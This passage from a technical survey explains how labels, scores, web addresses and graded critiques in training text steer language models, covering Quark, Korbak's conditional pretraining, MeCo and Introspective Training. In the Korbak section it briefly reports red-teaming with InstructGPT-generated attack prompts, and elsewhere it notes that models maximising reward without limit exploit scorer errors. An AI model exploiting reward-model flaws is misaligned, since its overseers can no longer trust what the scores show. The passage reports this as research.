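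Popularity signals have this problem too, because votes depend partly on luck. Suppose one kind of post reliably gets 300 votes, while another gets 2,000 votes once in a hundred times and 5 votes otherwise. A user who asks for posts with more than 1,000 votes gets only the second kind, which averages about 25 votes. StarCoder's top bucket for stars could likewise favour long shots over dependable work.

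Score-prompted models also have trouble combining parts of different recordings, which researchers call stitching. For example, some recordings might go from A to C and then to a dead end, while others go from B to C and then to the goal. The route from A to the goal is through C, but every recording that starts at A ends in failure. A model that learns from whole-journey scores therefore has no example of success from A to match the prompt. Older methods, which estimate the value of each situation step by step, can find this route, and they clearly beat the score-prompted methods on simulated mazes that required stitching. Decision Transformer did best on a pen-handling task that had only 25 recordings, all of people already doing it well.

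Researchers still use score prompts. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, lets a user set targets for several goals at once. Stitching remains a problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "the central limitation" of Decision Transformer and covers later versions designed to overcome it.

### A chess model that outplays its teachers

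A model can still do better than everyone it learned from, even without quality labels. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three models with 50 million parameters each on games from the chess site Lichess, using only players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The training text contained each game's moves and result but no ratings. The first two models played at a level of about 1500, while the third did not exceed the 1500 limit of its training data.

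They did this only at a very low temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses each move about as often as the players did. Lower temperatures favour the most common move. The usual method raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose that 60% of players find the right move in a position and the other 40% make four different blunders, 10% each. At a temperature of 1, the model also plays the right move 60% of the time. At 0.25, it plays it 99.7% of the time, because a lower temperature favors the most common move, much like a vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues proved that in their simplified setting, a model at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best player it learned from, because it only averages the players' play. They also found that most of the gain from lowering the temperature came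 from a few positions where avoiding a blunder mattered a lot.

Voting helps only when people make different mistakes. If 60% of players make the same mistake and 40% find the right move, lowering the temperature to 0.25 cuts the share of right moves from 40% to about 16%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that something similar explains the third model. They measured less variety in the moves from games of players rated up to 1500, and they suggest that a 1000 player resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. They also say that the result isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

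Averaging out errors therefore brings a model up to the level its teachers reach on a good day. Playing better than that would require moves that most of them would never choose, and voting makes such moves rarer. Chess also has an independent test of quality, which taste lacks. The engine that tested these models could beat them no matter how many players agreed on a move. If most people who rate pictures like saturated colour, averaging their ratings removes individual quirks but keeps this shared preference, and the same people may then judge the result an improvement.

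### Raising the best score in the data

Another way past the limit is to produce better examples. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) combined Decision Transformer's score prompt with control tokens like CTRL's, and let the model add to its own training data. To stop a large version of GPT-2 from writing offensive text, they scored its output with Google's Perspective API, which rates how rude or disrespectful a comment is.

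Quark repeats three steps. The model writes continuations for a set of prompts, the program sorts all the text collected so far into five equal groups by score, and the model trains on every group, with a different control token for each. In the next round, it writes new text given the token for the best group. A penalty keeps the model close to the original GPT-2 so that its language stays natural. The top token means the best fifth of the text collected so far, so the standard it represents rises as the model improves.

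Lu and colleagues then gave the model 10,000 harmless-looking prompts and generated 25 continuations for each. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic was 0.520 for the original GPT-2, 0.035 with Quark, and 0.044 with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The text generated with Quark was almost as fluent as the original model's.

They also used a separate set of prompts to test which parts of the method mattered. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger language model, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

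| Version of Quark | Chance of a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Variety of word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on all five groups | 0.035 | 12.7 | 0.79 |
| Trains on the best group only | 0.014 | 21.9 | 0.43 |
| Trains on all groups, but the original GPT-2 writes the new text | 0.183 | 12.5 | 0.78 |

Training on the best group alone made the text even less toxic but much less fluent and varied, probably because the model fitted too closely to a small set of examples. Labels on the original model's text reduced toxicity, but the last row shows that most of the remaining reduction came from using the improved model to generate the next round of text. The model thus surpassed the best of its original data, with "better" defined by the scorer in every round.

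That makes the scorer's faults more important. The same service supplied the training scores and the toxicity results, so Lu and colleagues also asked people to compare texts. People found Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. The split was even against PPO, at 12% each way, and also against DAPT, an older method whose chance of a toxic continuation was 0.360, ten times Quark's. Part of the gap between people and the scorer comes from the measures, since one toxic text in 25 is easy to miss when comparing single texts. But the comparison gives no evidence that people would notice a tenfold difference in the score.

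Lu and colleagues warn that their models inherit the biases of the Perspective API and don't guarantee safe text. They also suggest that developers delete the parameters for the low-scoring control tokens before releasing such a model, so that users can't easily ask for the worst text. This is possible because each control token has its own small set of parameters.

### Labelling every sentence from the start

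Quark corrects a model that has already learned to write offensive text. Korbak and colleagues attached scores to text during pretraining to test whether a model could learn from offensive text without learning to write it. They used the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and trained each model from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. The tokens came from 1.95 million documents in The Pile for the tasks on offensive text and personal information, and from 1.5 million files of GitHub code for the task on Python style.

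An automatic scorer gave each sentence, or each line of code, a reward R. The researchers compared ordinary training with five ways of using that reward:

| Method | What happens to low-scoring text | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | It stays, with a "bad" token in front | No other method beat it on both reward and general ability in any task |
| Filtering | Documents with a low average reward are left out, and the rest repeat | Strong on reward, with a loss of general ability in two tasks |
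| Unlikelihood training | The model learns to make its words less probable | Much less offensive text, but little change in the other tasks |
| Reward-weighted regression | It counts for less, in proportion to exp(R/β) | Small gains and a clear loss of general ability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | The same, after subtracting the reward the model expected | Much the same |

Conditional training is the method of CTRL with a label on each segment instead of each document. A segment gets the "good" token if its reward reaches a threshold and the "bad" token otherwise. With cᵢ for the token and xᵢ for the segment, training maximises

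log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

This is the ordinary training formula applied to text with the tokens inserted. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling each segment worked substantially better than labelling whole documents, which makes sense because one insult would otherwise get a long article labelled "bad" throughout. They left about 1% of sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved the model's general ability. To generate text, they put the "good" token at the start and set the probability of the "bad" token to zero.

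A sentence counted as "good" only if the classifier gave it a probability of at most 0.00056 of being offensive. For the other two tasks, a segment with even one detected piece of personal information or one style error was "bad". These strict thresholds meant that much harmless text was labeled "bad" and that using the "good" token as a prompt amounted to requesting nearly flawless text.

The researchers then had each model write 4,096 samples. The average probability of offensiveness was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training, a fall of 92%. The conditional model's average was still falling when training ended, which suggests that more data would have lowered it further. Its samples were somewhat less varied than the ordinary model's, but they didn't collapse into repetition.

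The labels did little harm to the model's general ability, except in writing working code. The model was slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage, and about as good on a set of language-understanding tests after further training on them. The researchers also measured how closely each model's predictions matched GPT-3's, but they point out that this measure favours models trained in the ordinary way, as GPT-3 was.

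Korbak and colleagues also used another language model, InstructGPT, to attack the models. In each of ten rounds, the researchers gave it prompts that had already drawn out bad text, and it wrote similar ones. After the last round, conditional training still scored up to ten times better than ordinary training on offensive text and personal information. Unlikelihood training resisted the attacks best on offensive text and worst on personal information. But the prompts kept getting more effective against every model, with no sign of levelling off, and the researchers conclude that none of the models is completely safe.

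### Early labels against late ones

Developers usually add preferences after pretraining. To compare the two approaches, the researchers switched an ordinary model to labelled text partway through its training. The table shows the personal-information score, where lower is better.

| Training text with labels | Score |
|---|---|
| All 3.32 billion tokens | 0.0013 |
| The last 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
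| About the last 330 million | 0.0023 |

Labelling throughout also gave better scores on the other two tasks. The attacker needed ten rounds to bring the fully labelled model to the score a late-labelled one had after one round. The researchers think it is better for a model to learn good behaviour from the start than to learn bad behaviour and then unlearn it.

The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the model with early labels also had two to ten times as much labelled text as the models with late labels. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the labels' timing from the effect of their number. A fairer test would give two models the same amount of labelled text, one in the first half of training and the other in the second. The models with late labels also had to learn two new tokens, and their results got noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens after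 the switch. For the shortest run, that was almost a third of the time available.

The comparison was with further training on labelled text, not with the reinforcement learning from human feedback that was already common in chatbots. Korbak and colleagues tried a form of reinforcement learning but left it out because they couldn't get competitive results. On the other hand, even their shortest run used feedback for 10% of the training, far more than developers typically used for later tuning, which should have helped the models that received feedback late.

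The result might not hold for larger models, since 124 million parameters was tiny even in 2023. Korbak and colleagues find it encouraging that Google had obtained good results on offensive text in its much larger model PaLM 2 by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data. Later researchers extended such labels from offensive words to a model's behavior.

### Whose preferences the scores record

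Three programs, not people, scored the training text in what Korbak and colleagues call pretraining with human feedback. The programs differ in how closely their scores reflect human preferences.

Detoxify, the classifier for offensive text, comes closest. It was trained on online comments that people had rated for rudeness and disrespect, so its score estimates how those raters would have reacted. It was made for short comments, which is one reason the researchers split documents into sentences.

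The detector for personal information looked for patterns such as email addresses and card numbers, and for names of people, places and organisations. By that standard, "Napoleon was born in Corsica" contains personal information. Someone who worries about privacy doesn't want a model to reveal a stranger's phone number, but probably doesn't mind if it mentions where Napoleon was born. A low score may therefore mean that a model protects private data, that it avoids naming people, places and organisations in general, or both.

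The Python style checker measured departures from a published style guide, as intended, so a program can satisfy it and still give the wrong answer every time. Programmers care about style, but most would rather have untidy code that works.

The same three programs also scored the finished models. The fall from 0.0141 to 0.0011 shows that a small model can learn what a scorer rewards and produce it on request. It doesn't measure how much less offensive people would find the text, and the human comparisons in *Quark* are a reason not to assume that people's judgments would match the scores. The study leaves open how the labels would work with a better judge of human preferences.

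Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, discusses the problem of finding such a judge. Even with human raters, a single score hides their disagreements. In two well-known studies, paid raters agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time, and other comparisons found 63% and 77% agreement between raters and researchers. The raters may also differ from the wider population. Korbak would prefer a training signal that reflects several views of what is right, and describes the thesis's methods as "far from being satisfactory solutions" to the problem of making models act as people want.

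The thesis also shows how closely control tokens are related to post-training. Conditional training aims at the distribution

p(x|good) ∝ p(x) p(good|x)

which is Bayes' rule again. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training raises a reward model's score r(x) while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its pretrained version. In the ideal case this produces p(x) exp(r(x)/β). If p(good|x) is defined as exp(r(x)), the result is

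p(x) p(good|x)^(1/β)

This is the same expression as ideal guidance in an image generator, with 1/β in place of w. A weaker penalty moves the model further towards outputs that the scorer rates highly, just as stronger guidance moves an image generator further towards a tag.

In both expressions, p(x) keeps the output close to text that people have written. Korbak sees this as a safeguard, because every reward model has errors and a model trained to maximize reward without limit will exploit them. The same factor made it hard to get Decision Transformer to produce moves that nobody had played. A developer who wants results well beyond the training data has to weaken this constraint, as Quark does a little in each round, and then depends more on the scorer being right. Staying close to human text doesn't protect against labels that were wrong from the start. For example, a model that has learned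 to avoid place names will still write human-sounding sentences, but they will mention fewer places.

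## Web addresses as labels in pretraining, 2024 and 2025

Korbak and colleagues needed a program to score every sentence of their training text. Web addresses require no such program because web collections usually record them, but an address contains no rating of the document's quality. It can work as a quality label only if the model learns from the documents which addresses tend to come with good text. Two groups of researchers tested whether language models can do this, using artificial data in which they controlled how useful each source was.

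### Marking the useful facts

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many facts a model can store. They generated biographies of people who don't exist, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They measured this knowledge in bits. A fact with two equally likely values counts as one bit, and a birth city chosen from 200 counts as about 7.6. Models trained on every fact 1,000 times, in varied wording, stored about 2 bits per parameter. Models trained on every fact 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter.

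The researchers then added junk text to the biographies, so that only an eighth of the training text described the original people. The rest described people from a pool of 100 million, so large that the model had little chance of learning about any of them.

| Training text | Times the model saw each useful fact | Capacity for useful facts |
|---|---|---|
| Useful biographies only | 100 | 1 (the baseline) |
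| Seven eighths junk | 100 | about 1/20 |
| Seven eighths junk | 300 | about 1/3 |
| Seven eighths junk | 1,000 | about 3/4 |
| Seven eighths junk, with a token before each useful biography | 100 | about 1/2 |
| Seven eighths junk, with the token | 300 | 1 |

Putting a single special token before each useful biography recovered most of what the model had lost to the junk. Nothing in the training text explained the token, and the two kinds of biography otherwise looked alike. The token probably helped because it let the model memorise the marked facts and predict the rest only vaguely. Marking the junk instead also worked, so the token only had to separate the two kinds of text, not mark the good one.

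In this experiment, "useful" knowledge meant knowledge that appeared frequently. All the biographies were fictitious, and a false statement that appeared 100 times would have counted as useful. Junk that consisted of many variations on the lives of only 1,000 people did no harm, because the model learned those few facts quickly. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that putting an address such as wikipedia.org before each web document would have the same benefit as their token, but their experiments didn't include real addresses.

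### A tag with a good record

Frequency is a poor test of a source's reliability, since some sources repeat themselves a lot. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested whether a source's statements agree with the rest of the training data, which is closer to reliability.

The researchers gave 4,000 famous people meaningless aliases and trained Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages. The first stage contained questions and answers about the aliases, such as what "xyz" did for a living (she was a queen). It also contained definitions stating whom each alias stood for. Every definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of six characters. The first tag appeared only on definitions that agreed with the answers, such as one stating that "xyz" was Cleopatra, and the second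 only on definitions that did not.

The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some with the first tag and some with the second, and all of them were now correct. When the researchers then asked about the people these aliases referred to, the model answered more questions correctly if the definition had carried the first tag. The difference was "small but significant" over 20 repetitions, each with new tags and aliases. The second stage had no questions, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. The model learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition about equally well, but it used the definitions with the first tag more in its answers.

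In a variation, the researchers made the tags less reliable. When both tags came with correct definitions half the time, the model ignored the tags and relied on whether a definition fitted the answers. At 95% reliability, wrong definitions with the good tag influenced the model's answers more than correct definitions with the bad one.

The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't fully explain it, and one result conflicts with the simple explanation. When they introduced a third tag in the second stage and asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with the unfamiliar tag than with the reliable one. This result disappeared when they trained on all the data at once.

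A model in this experiment learns more readily from a source that has agreed with its other data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread misconceptions and conspiracy theories could give a source the same advantage, because many pages that repeat the same error also agree with one another. They used only toy datasets, and it was still unknown whether the effect occurs in ordinary pretraining.

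### The address before each document

Gao and colleagues applied the idea to ordinary web text with a method called MeCo ("metadata conditioning then cooldown"). For the first 90% of training, each document begins with the name of its site, for example "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The model is trained to predict the document's text but not the address. For the last 10%, the cooldown, the documents have no addresses, so that the finished model also works for users who don't supply one.

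The main experiment used models with 1.6 billion parameters and the web collection from *DataComp-LM*, which a classifier had already filtered. The scores below are averages over ten standard tests of knowledge and common sense. Each prompt included five worked examples and no web address.

| Training | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 160 billion | 55.7 |
| Ordinary, on a further selection by the classifier | 160 billion | 56.0 |
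| Ordinary, with more data | 240 billion | 56.7 |
| Addresses throughout, no cooldown | 160 billion | 50.3 |
| 90% of documents with addresses, mixed throughout | 160 billion | 56.4 |
| MeCo | 160 billion | 56.7 |

MeCo matched the ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens while using 33% less data. It also improved results more than a second round of filtering did. The cooldown was essential, since a model trained only on documents with addresses scored 37.2 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, compared with 64.8 for the ordinary model.

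MeCo helped at every model size Gao and colleagues tried, from 600 million parameters (a gain of 0.2 points) to 8 billion (0.6), and on two other web collections. In the main experiment, it gained 5.2 points on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but lost 1.6 on a test about social situations. It was no better than the ordinary model at predicting new text. Because pretraining is expensive, the researchers trained each model only once. To estimate the role of chance, they repeated the last tenth of one run with different data, which changed the average score by about 0.1 points. Different random starting points might have changed it more.

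### Asking for a site

A user of a MeCo model can put a web address before a prompt, much as a CTRL user chose a code. Gao and colleagues tested the addresses of two real sites on questions without worked examples: 4chan, an anonymous message board with a reputation for offensive posts, and Fact Monster, a trivia site.

| Address in the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
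|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

Fact Monster's address raised the CommonsenseQA score by 6.2 points and 4chan's lowered it by 1.1, so most of the 7.3-point gap between them comes from Fact Monster. The test doesn't show whether the score rose because the site is more reliable or because its address indicated what form of text to expect. A trivia site consists of short questions and answers, and the prompt had no worked examples to show that format. The test also left out the ordinary model, so it can't show how much of the effect came from training with addresses.

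A second test did include the ordinary model, and used worked examples and an invented address for each task. The researchers made up names such as www.factcheckfun.com and www.socialskillsassessment.com without trying out alternatives. The addresses raised MeCo's average from 56.7 to 57.2 and the ordinary model's from 55.7 to 55.8. The results for single tasks are less clear. On CommonsenseQA, the invented address added 1.4 points for MeCo and 1.3 for the ordinary model. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, it added 1.6 and 1.9. On ARC-Easy, both models got worse. In their introduction, Gao and colleagues credit a six-point gain to the invented site factquizmaster.com, but their detailed results list that gain under the real site Fact Monster. On OpenBookQA, the task for which they invented factquizmaster.com, the address added 0.4 points.

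The address en.wikipedia.org also made the output less offensive. The researchers generated 4,096 texts from each model, with and without the address, and scored them with Detoxify, the classifier that Korbak and colleagues had used. The address lowered the average score for both models, but more for MeCo. With the address, MeCo's average was several times lower than the ordinary model's without it. Encyclopedia articles are rarely abusive, so a model given Wikipedia's address can get a low score by writing one. The test doesn't show whether the address would also keep the output polite if the model were writing an argument.

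### Random strings in place of addresses

To test what an address contributes during training, Gao and colleagues replaced each site's address with a random string. Every Wikipedia page might start with "7dsjuj3a-olp0", and every page from another site with a different string, so the documents stayed in the same groups. The model trained on these strings scored 56.7, the same as MeCo.

Results with other labels confirmed that the grouping matters. Labelling documents only by the ending of the site name, such as "org", gave 56.2. Naming the most common 2% of sites and marking all others "unknown" gave 56.3, even though the named sites supplied 65% of the documents. Short topics written by another language model, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6, but producing them took about as much computing as training the model.

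The random strings directly support the claim that telling a model which documents belong together helps it learn. The gain in training doesn't require the model to link documents to their source's reputation, such as the common view that Wikipedia is more reliable than 4chan. Other web pages may discuss the reputation of both sites by name, but a model that sees only random strings can't connect that discussion to the documents, and it learned just as much.

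A model could still form its own estimate of each source when the labels are random strings. The tags in the experiments of Krasheninnikov and colleagues were random strings too, and their model learned to treat them differently. A model could similarly learn to associate a string with careful, informative pages if the string always precedes them. Gao and colleagues leave open whether the model learns to give more weight to useful sources or just organises the data better without learning which groups are good.

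Grouping can't explain any effect of an invented address like factcheckfun.com, because the training data contained no documents from that site for the model to imitate. It must come from what the model learned about parts of the name, such as "fact" and "check", in real addresses and ordinary text. A new random string would offer no such clues. Readable words in an address therefore matter little when the model learns from the data, but they can matter when a user writes a prompt. The invented names describe quizzes and tests, so they are better evidence that the model picks up a site's likely subject and format than that it judges the site's reliability.

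Gao and colleagues do not report prompting the random-string model with Wikipedia's string. If doing so made its output as inoffensive as MeCo's, then steering towards a real site would also require only grouping.

Later work on news gives clearer evidence that models can use the information in a label. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained models on articles that began with their web address, country and continent. They then asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, changing the country named in the label each time. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with labels shifted towards the right local answer for both countries in 24.1% of cases, compared with 21.4% for a model of the same size trained on the same articles without labels. Most of the ability evidently came from ordinary training, since country names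 also have meaning outside labels, and labelled pretraining added a little.

### When the prompt is too short

Labels can also make a model worse. A model that always learns from labelled text has less reason to practise recognising a source by its content, and it may need that skill when a user gives no label. If x is the prompt, y the continuation and j the label, then a model without a label has to calculate

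p(y|x) = Σ p(j|x) × p(y|x, j)

where the sum runs over all possible labels. As in the example of careful and careless programmers, the first factor is a guess at the source and the second is what that source would write next. Supplying j in training makes the second factor easier to learn but takes away practice at the first.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested this with artificial languages. Each grammar builds sentences in five steps and uses one of two rule sets at each step, so there are 32 possible grammars. The labels named the rule sets for none, one, three or all five steps. For the labelled models, half the training sentences carried these labels and half had blanks in their place. After training, the researchers gave each model the beginnings of sentences, without labels, and counted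 how often it finished them grammatically.

| Steps named by the label in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

With a prompt of five symbols, the models trained on detailed labels failed almost completely. Higuchi and colleagues also tried to identify the grammar from each model's internal state. After five symbols, they did no better than chance for the models trained with three or five labels, but much better for the model trained without labels. With longer prompts, the difference nearly vanished and moderate labelling gave a small advantage, though the fullest labels never gave a clear one.

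The models' average error in predicting the next symbol was the same with and without labels in training, so a developer who tracked only that error would have missed the failure. Real prompts are probably less vulnerable, because five English words reveal far more about their likely source than five symbols from an artificial language, and a web address gives much less information about a text than a full set of grammar rules does. The study explains how labels can do harm, but its drop from 81% to zero shouldn't be read as an estimate of the effect on real models.

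### Addresses, quality scores and topics

If addresses help by grouping documents, other labels might work as well, including labels that state a document's quality. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared three kinds of label on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, using models with 1.5 billion parameters. The labels were the full web address, a score for educational value from a classifier trained on a language model's grades, and one of 576 combinations of topic and format, such as health and knowledge article. They mixed in 10% of documents without labels throughout training instead of saving them for the end. The table gives average scores on nine tests, again without labels in the prompt.

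| Label in training | No worked examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Web address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Address and quality score | 45.8 | 46.1 |
| MeCo | 46.2 | 46.7 |

Only the address helped, and only when the prompt contained worked examples. With such prompts, the model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the result that the ordinary model reached after 100 billion. Adding a quality score to the address removed the gain. The need for longer prompts agrees with the grammar experiment, but worked examples also show the model what form the answer should take, so length may not be the only reason.

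Fan and colleagues could not reproduce MeCo's improvement, but they note that they used different data, a different model and different test software. Web addresses did help in their own experiments, which suggests that labeling training text with addresses works and that the benefit of MeCo's two-stage schedule is less certain.

The labels that didn't speed up training still steered the output. The researchers had the models continue 50 health prompts, using guidance as in image generators at a strength of 1.5, and GPT-4o graded the results out of 10. Asking for a health article raised the topic-labelled model's grade from 8.0 to 9.1, and the prompt "Quality Score: 5" raised the quality-labelled model's grade from 8.2 to 8.7. On history prompts, however, the same quality prompt raised the grade of an ordinary model, trained without such labels, from 5.5 to 7.0, while the labelled model's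 grade rose only from 5.4 to 6.5. On those prompts, the score seems to have worked partly as a quality phrase, through the meaning its words have in ordinary text.

Putting a site's address in the prompt can also lead the model to imitate the site's style without its accuracy. When the prompt "Paris is known for" appeared under the address of a medical news site, the model produced text about the city's "150 years of medical excellence" and wrongly placed the discovery of insulin and X-rays there. Insulin was discovered in Toronto and X-rays in Würzburg. Under the address of the New York Times, the model produced a neat list that wrongly described Paris as the largest city in Europe.

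The same laboratory soon found that quality scores can speed up training if they are finer. The scores in the first study had only three levels, since the collection excluded everything below 3 out of 5. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) used steps ten times finer, so that a document might be labeled 37 instead of 4. The average with worked examples rose to 47.3, and the model again needed only 60 billion tokens to catch up with the ordinary one. Finer topic labels also reached 47.3. The researchers conclude that labels need to be fine-grained to speed up training. That is consistent with the grouping explanation, since finer labels make smaller and more uniform groups. The gain therefore doesn't have to come from knowing which documents are better. Developers have begun to use such labels in large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model whose pretraining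 documents began with their content type, language, domain and source.

In *Beyond URLs*, the researchers also put the same five meaningless tokens before nearly every document. The average rose to 47.1, a gain a little under half of that from addresses. Grouping can't easily explain this, because identical tokens don't sort documents into groups. The researchers then gave the model artificial documents of low, medium and high quality and measured how strongly it drew on each of the five tokens while processing them. The pattern differed between quality levels, but didn't separate as clearly by topic or format. The model had apparently learned to detect something about quality without any label. What it detected depends on how the artificial documents differed, and may have been fluency and organisation rather than accuracy.

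## Graded quality labels and written critiques, 2025 and 2026

Votes and web addresses leave developers to guess what a label measures. Developers can remove some of that guesswork by writing down what counts as good text and having a language model grade every document against the list. Cui and colleagues, from the chip maker NVIDIA and three American universities, did this in a method called Introspective Training. Their judge was an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. It reasoned about each document and scored it from 1 to 5 on five axes:

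- **Writing style:** fluent, polished and engaging prose.
- **Expertise:** advanced ideas that assume prior knowledge.
- **Educational value:** clear explanations, often with steps or examples.
- **Factual density and accuracy:** many precise facts, all of them correct.
- **Efficiency:** no repetition or padding.

The judge then gave an overall score, which became a label from "[low]" to "[high]", and wrote a critique of one or two sentences. The rubric had no rule for combining the five scores, so that was left to the judge.

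The axes can conflict. A page that used "If I live in Los Angeles, then I live in California" to teach elementary logic got 5 for efficiency, 4 for educational value, 2 for expertise and 3 overall. A beginner might have found it ideal. The accuracy score also depends on which errors the judge detects. An answer about whether dogs are heavier than cats got full marks on every axis, although it wrongly defined a p-value as the probability of observing the difference, rather than one at least that large, if the two averages were equal.

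### Training on the grades

Cui and colleagues placed the label before the document and trained the model to predict both. In one experiment, they trained their main model, which had 7.5 billion parameters, from scratch on about 106 billion tokens of web pages, science, mathematics and code. They labelled only two curated collections of mathematics and code, which made up 15% of the source text but about 22% of the training tokens because they trained on the mathematics twice.

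| Test | Ordinary training | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35.8 | 50.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| HumanEval (code) | 32.8 | 37.7 |
| MBPP (code) | 50.2 | 58.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 40.4 | 42.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge) | 19.6 | 24.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 58.1 | 56.1 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 65.6 | 65.8 |
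| Average | 43.1 | 48.7 |

Most of the gain was in mathematics and code, the subjects that carried labels. In experiments that continued the training of a partly trained model, labelling reached the same scores with up to 2.8 times less computing. That comparison includes the cost of the judge:

total computing = 6NT + 2MA

Here N is the size of the trained model, T the number of tokens it trains on, M the size of the judge, and A the number of tokens the judge reads and writes. The judge grades each document once, while some training runs went through the text up to 16 times.

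Labels also helped a 12-billion-parameter model that had already seen 18 trillion tokens, but the starting scores put that result in a different light:

| Test | Before further training | After ordinary training | After labelled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.1 | 78.3 | 87.5 |
| MATH | 77.6 | 66.1 | 69.6 |
| HumanEval | 59.0 | 59.7 | 70.0 |
| MBPP | 59.6 | 60.0 | 55.3 |

Further training on the mathematics collection made this model worse at mathematics, and the labels only reduced the decline. On code, the labels raised the score on one test considerably and lowered it on the other.

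The gains were smaller in post-training, at 0.8 to 1.7 points on three sets of example conversations. These sets contain mostly good examples, so grades from 1 to 5 bunch together. For one set, Cui and colleagues had the judge compare documents in pairs instead, with seven comparisons per document, and the gain rose from 1.7 points to 2.4. The new instructions also told the judge to verify each answer, so the pairwise comparisons may not account for the whole increase.

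### What the label does in the prompt

These scores come from prompts that began with a label. The next table shows what happened when Cui and colleagues varied the label. They used the 7.5-billion-parameter model after 95 billion tokens of ordinary training and one pass through the partly labelled mixture.

| Prompt | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
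| Ordinary model | 29.7 | 39.6 | 37.2 | 52.5 | 46.8 |
| Labelled model, no label | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 52.1 | 46.8 |
| [low] | 21.2 | 36.3 | 38.4 | 61.5 | 46.6 |
| [medium-low] | 32.4 | 43.5 | 46.5 | 61.5 | 50.4 |
| [medium] | 39.9 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 61.3 | 52.2 |
| [medium-high] | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 59.9 | 53.1 |
| [high] | 43.9 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 59.4 | 51.7 |

The model trained with quality labels gave better answers than the ordinary model only when the prompt included a high-quality label. MeCo's training with web addresses, by contrast, improved answers even when the prompt had no address.

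The grade mattered on GSM8K, where scores rose from 21.2 with "[low]" to 43.9 with "[high]". On MBPP every label helped, and "[low]" helped more than "[high]". Only the two curated collections carried labels, so any label, even a bad one, marked text as coming from those collections. The labels therefore probably worked as source labels on MBPP, much like a web address.

Cui and colleagues tried all five labels, and no label, on both models, then used the results on the test questions to choose which score to report for each. This treats both models equally, but it could raise the labelled model's score more because its average varied by 6.5 points. A user who asked for "[high]" would still have got 51.7, which is 4.9 points above the ordinary model, so the choice of label explains only a small part of the gain.

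### Critiques in place of grades

In another version, Cui and colleagues trained the model on the judge's written critiques instead of the labels. To prompt it, they had Anthropic's model Claude search the training critiques and write representative ones for each score. Adding a few short variants gave them 50 critiques to choose from, ranging from "A masterclass in technical documentation" to "Poor quality content". They tried the same critiques on the ordinary model.

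| Model | Best label in the prompt | Best critique in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.8 | 49.6 |
| Matching labels or critiques in training | 53.1 | 55.7 |

Critiques raised the average by 2.6 points more than labels did. But the ordinary model, which had never trained on a critique, gained 2.8 points from having one in its prompt, and its MATH score rose from 39.6 to 48.7. For that model the critique was a quality phrase, and the search through 50 candidates resembled the keyword searches for image generators. Compared with an ordinary model given the same kind of prompt, training on labels added 6.3 points and training on critiques added 6.1, so these averages show no extra training benefit from the critiques' added detail.

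The advantage of critiques also comes largely from GSM8K, where scores were 18.3 points higher with critiques than with labels. On the other seven tests the average advantage was 0.4 points, and on MATH scores were 5.1 points lower with critiques.

### A rubric that rewards conventional code

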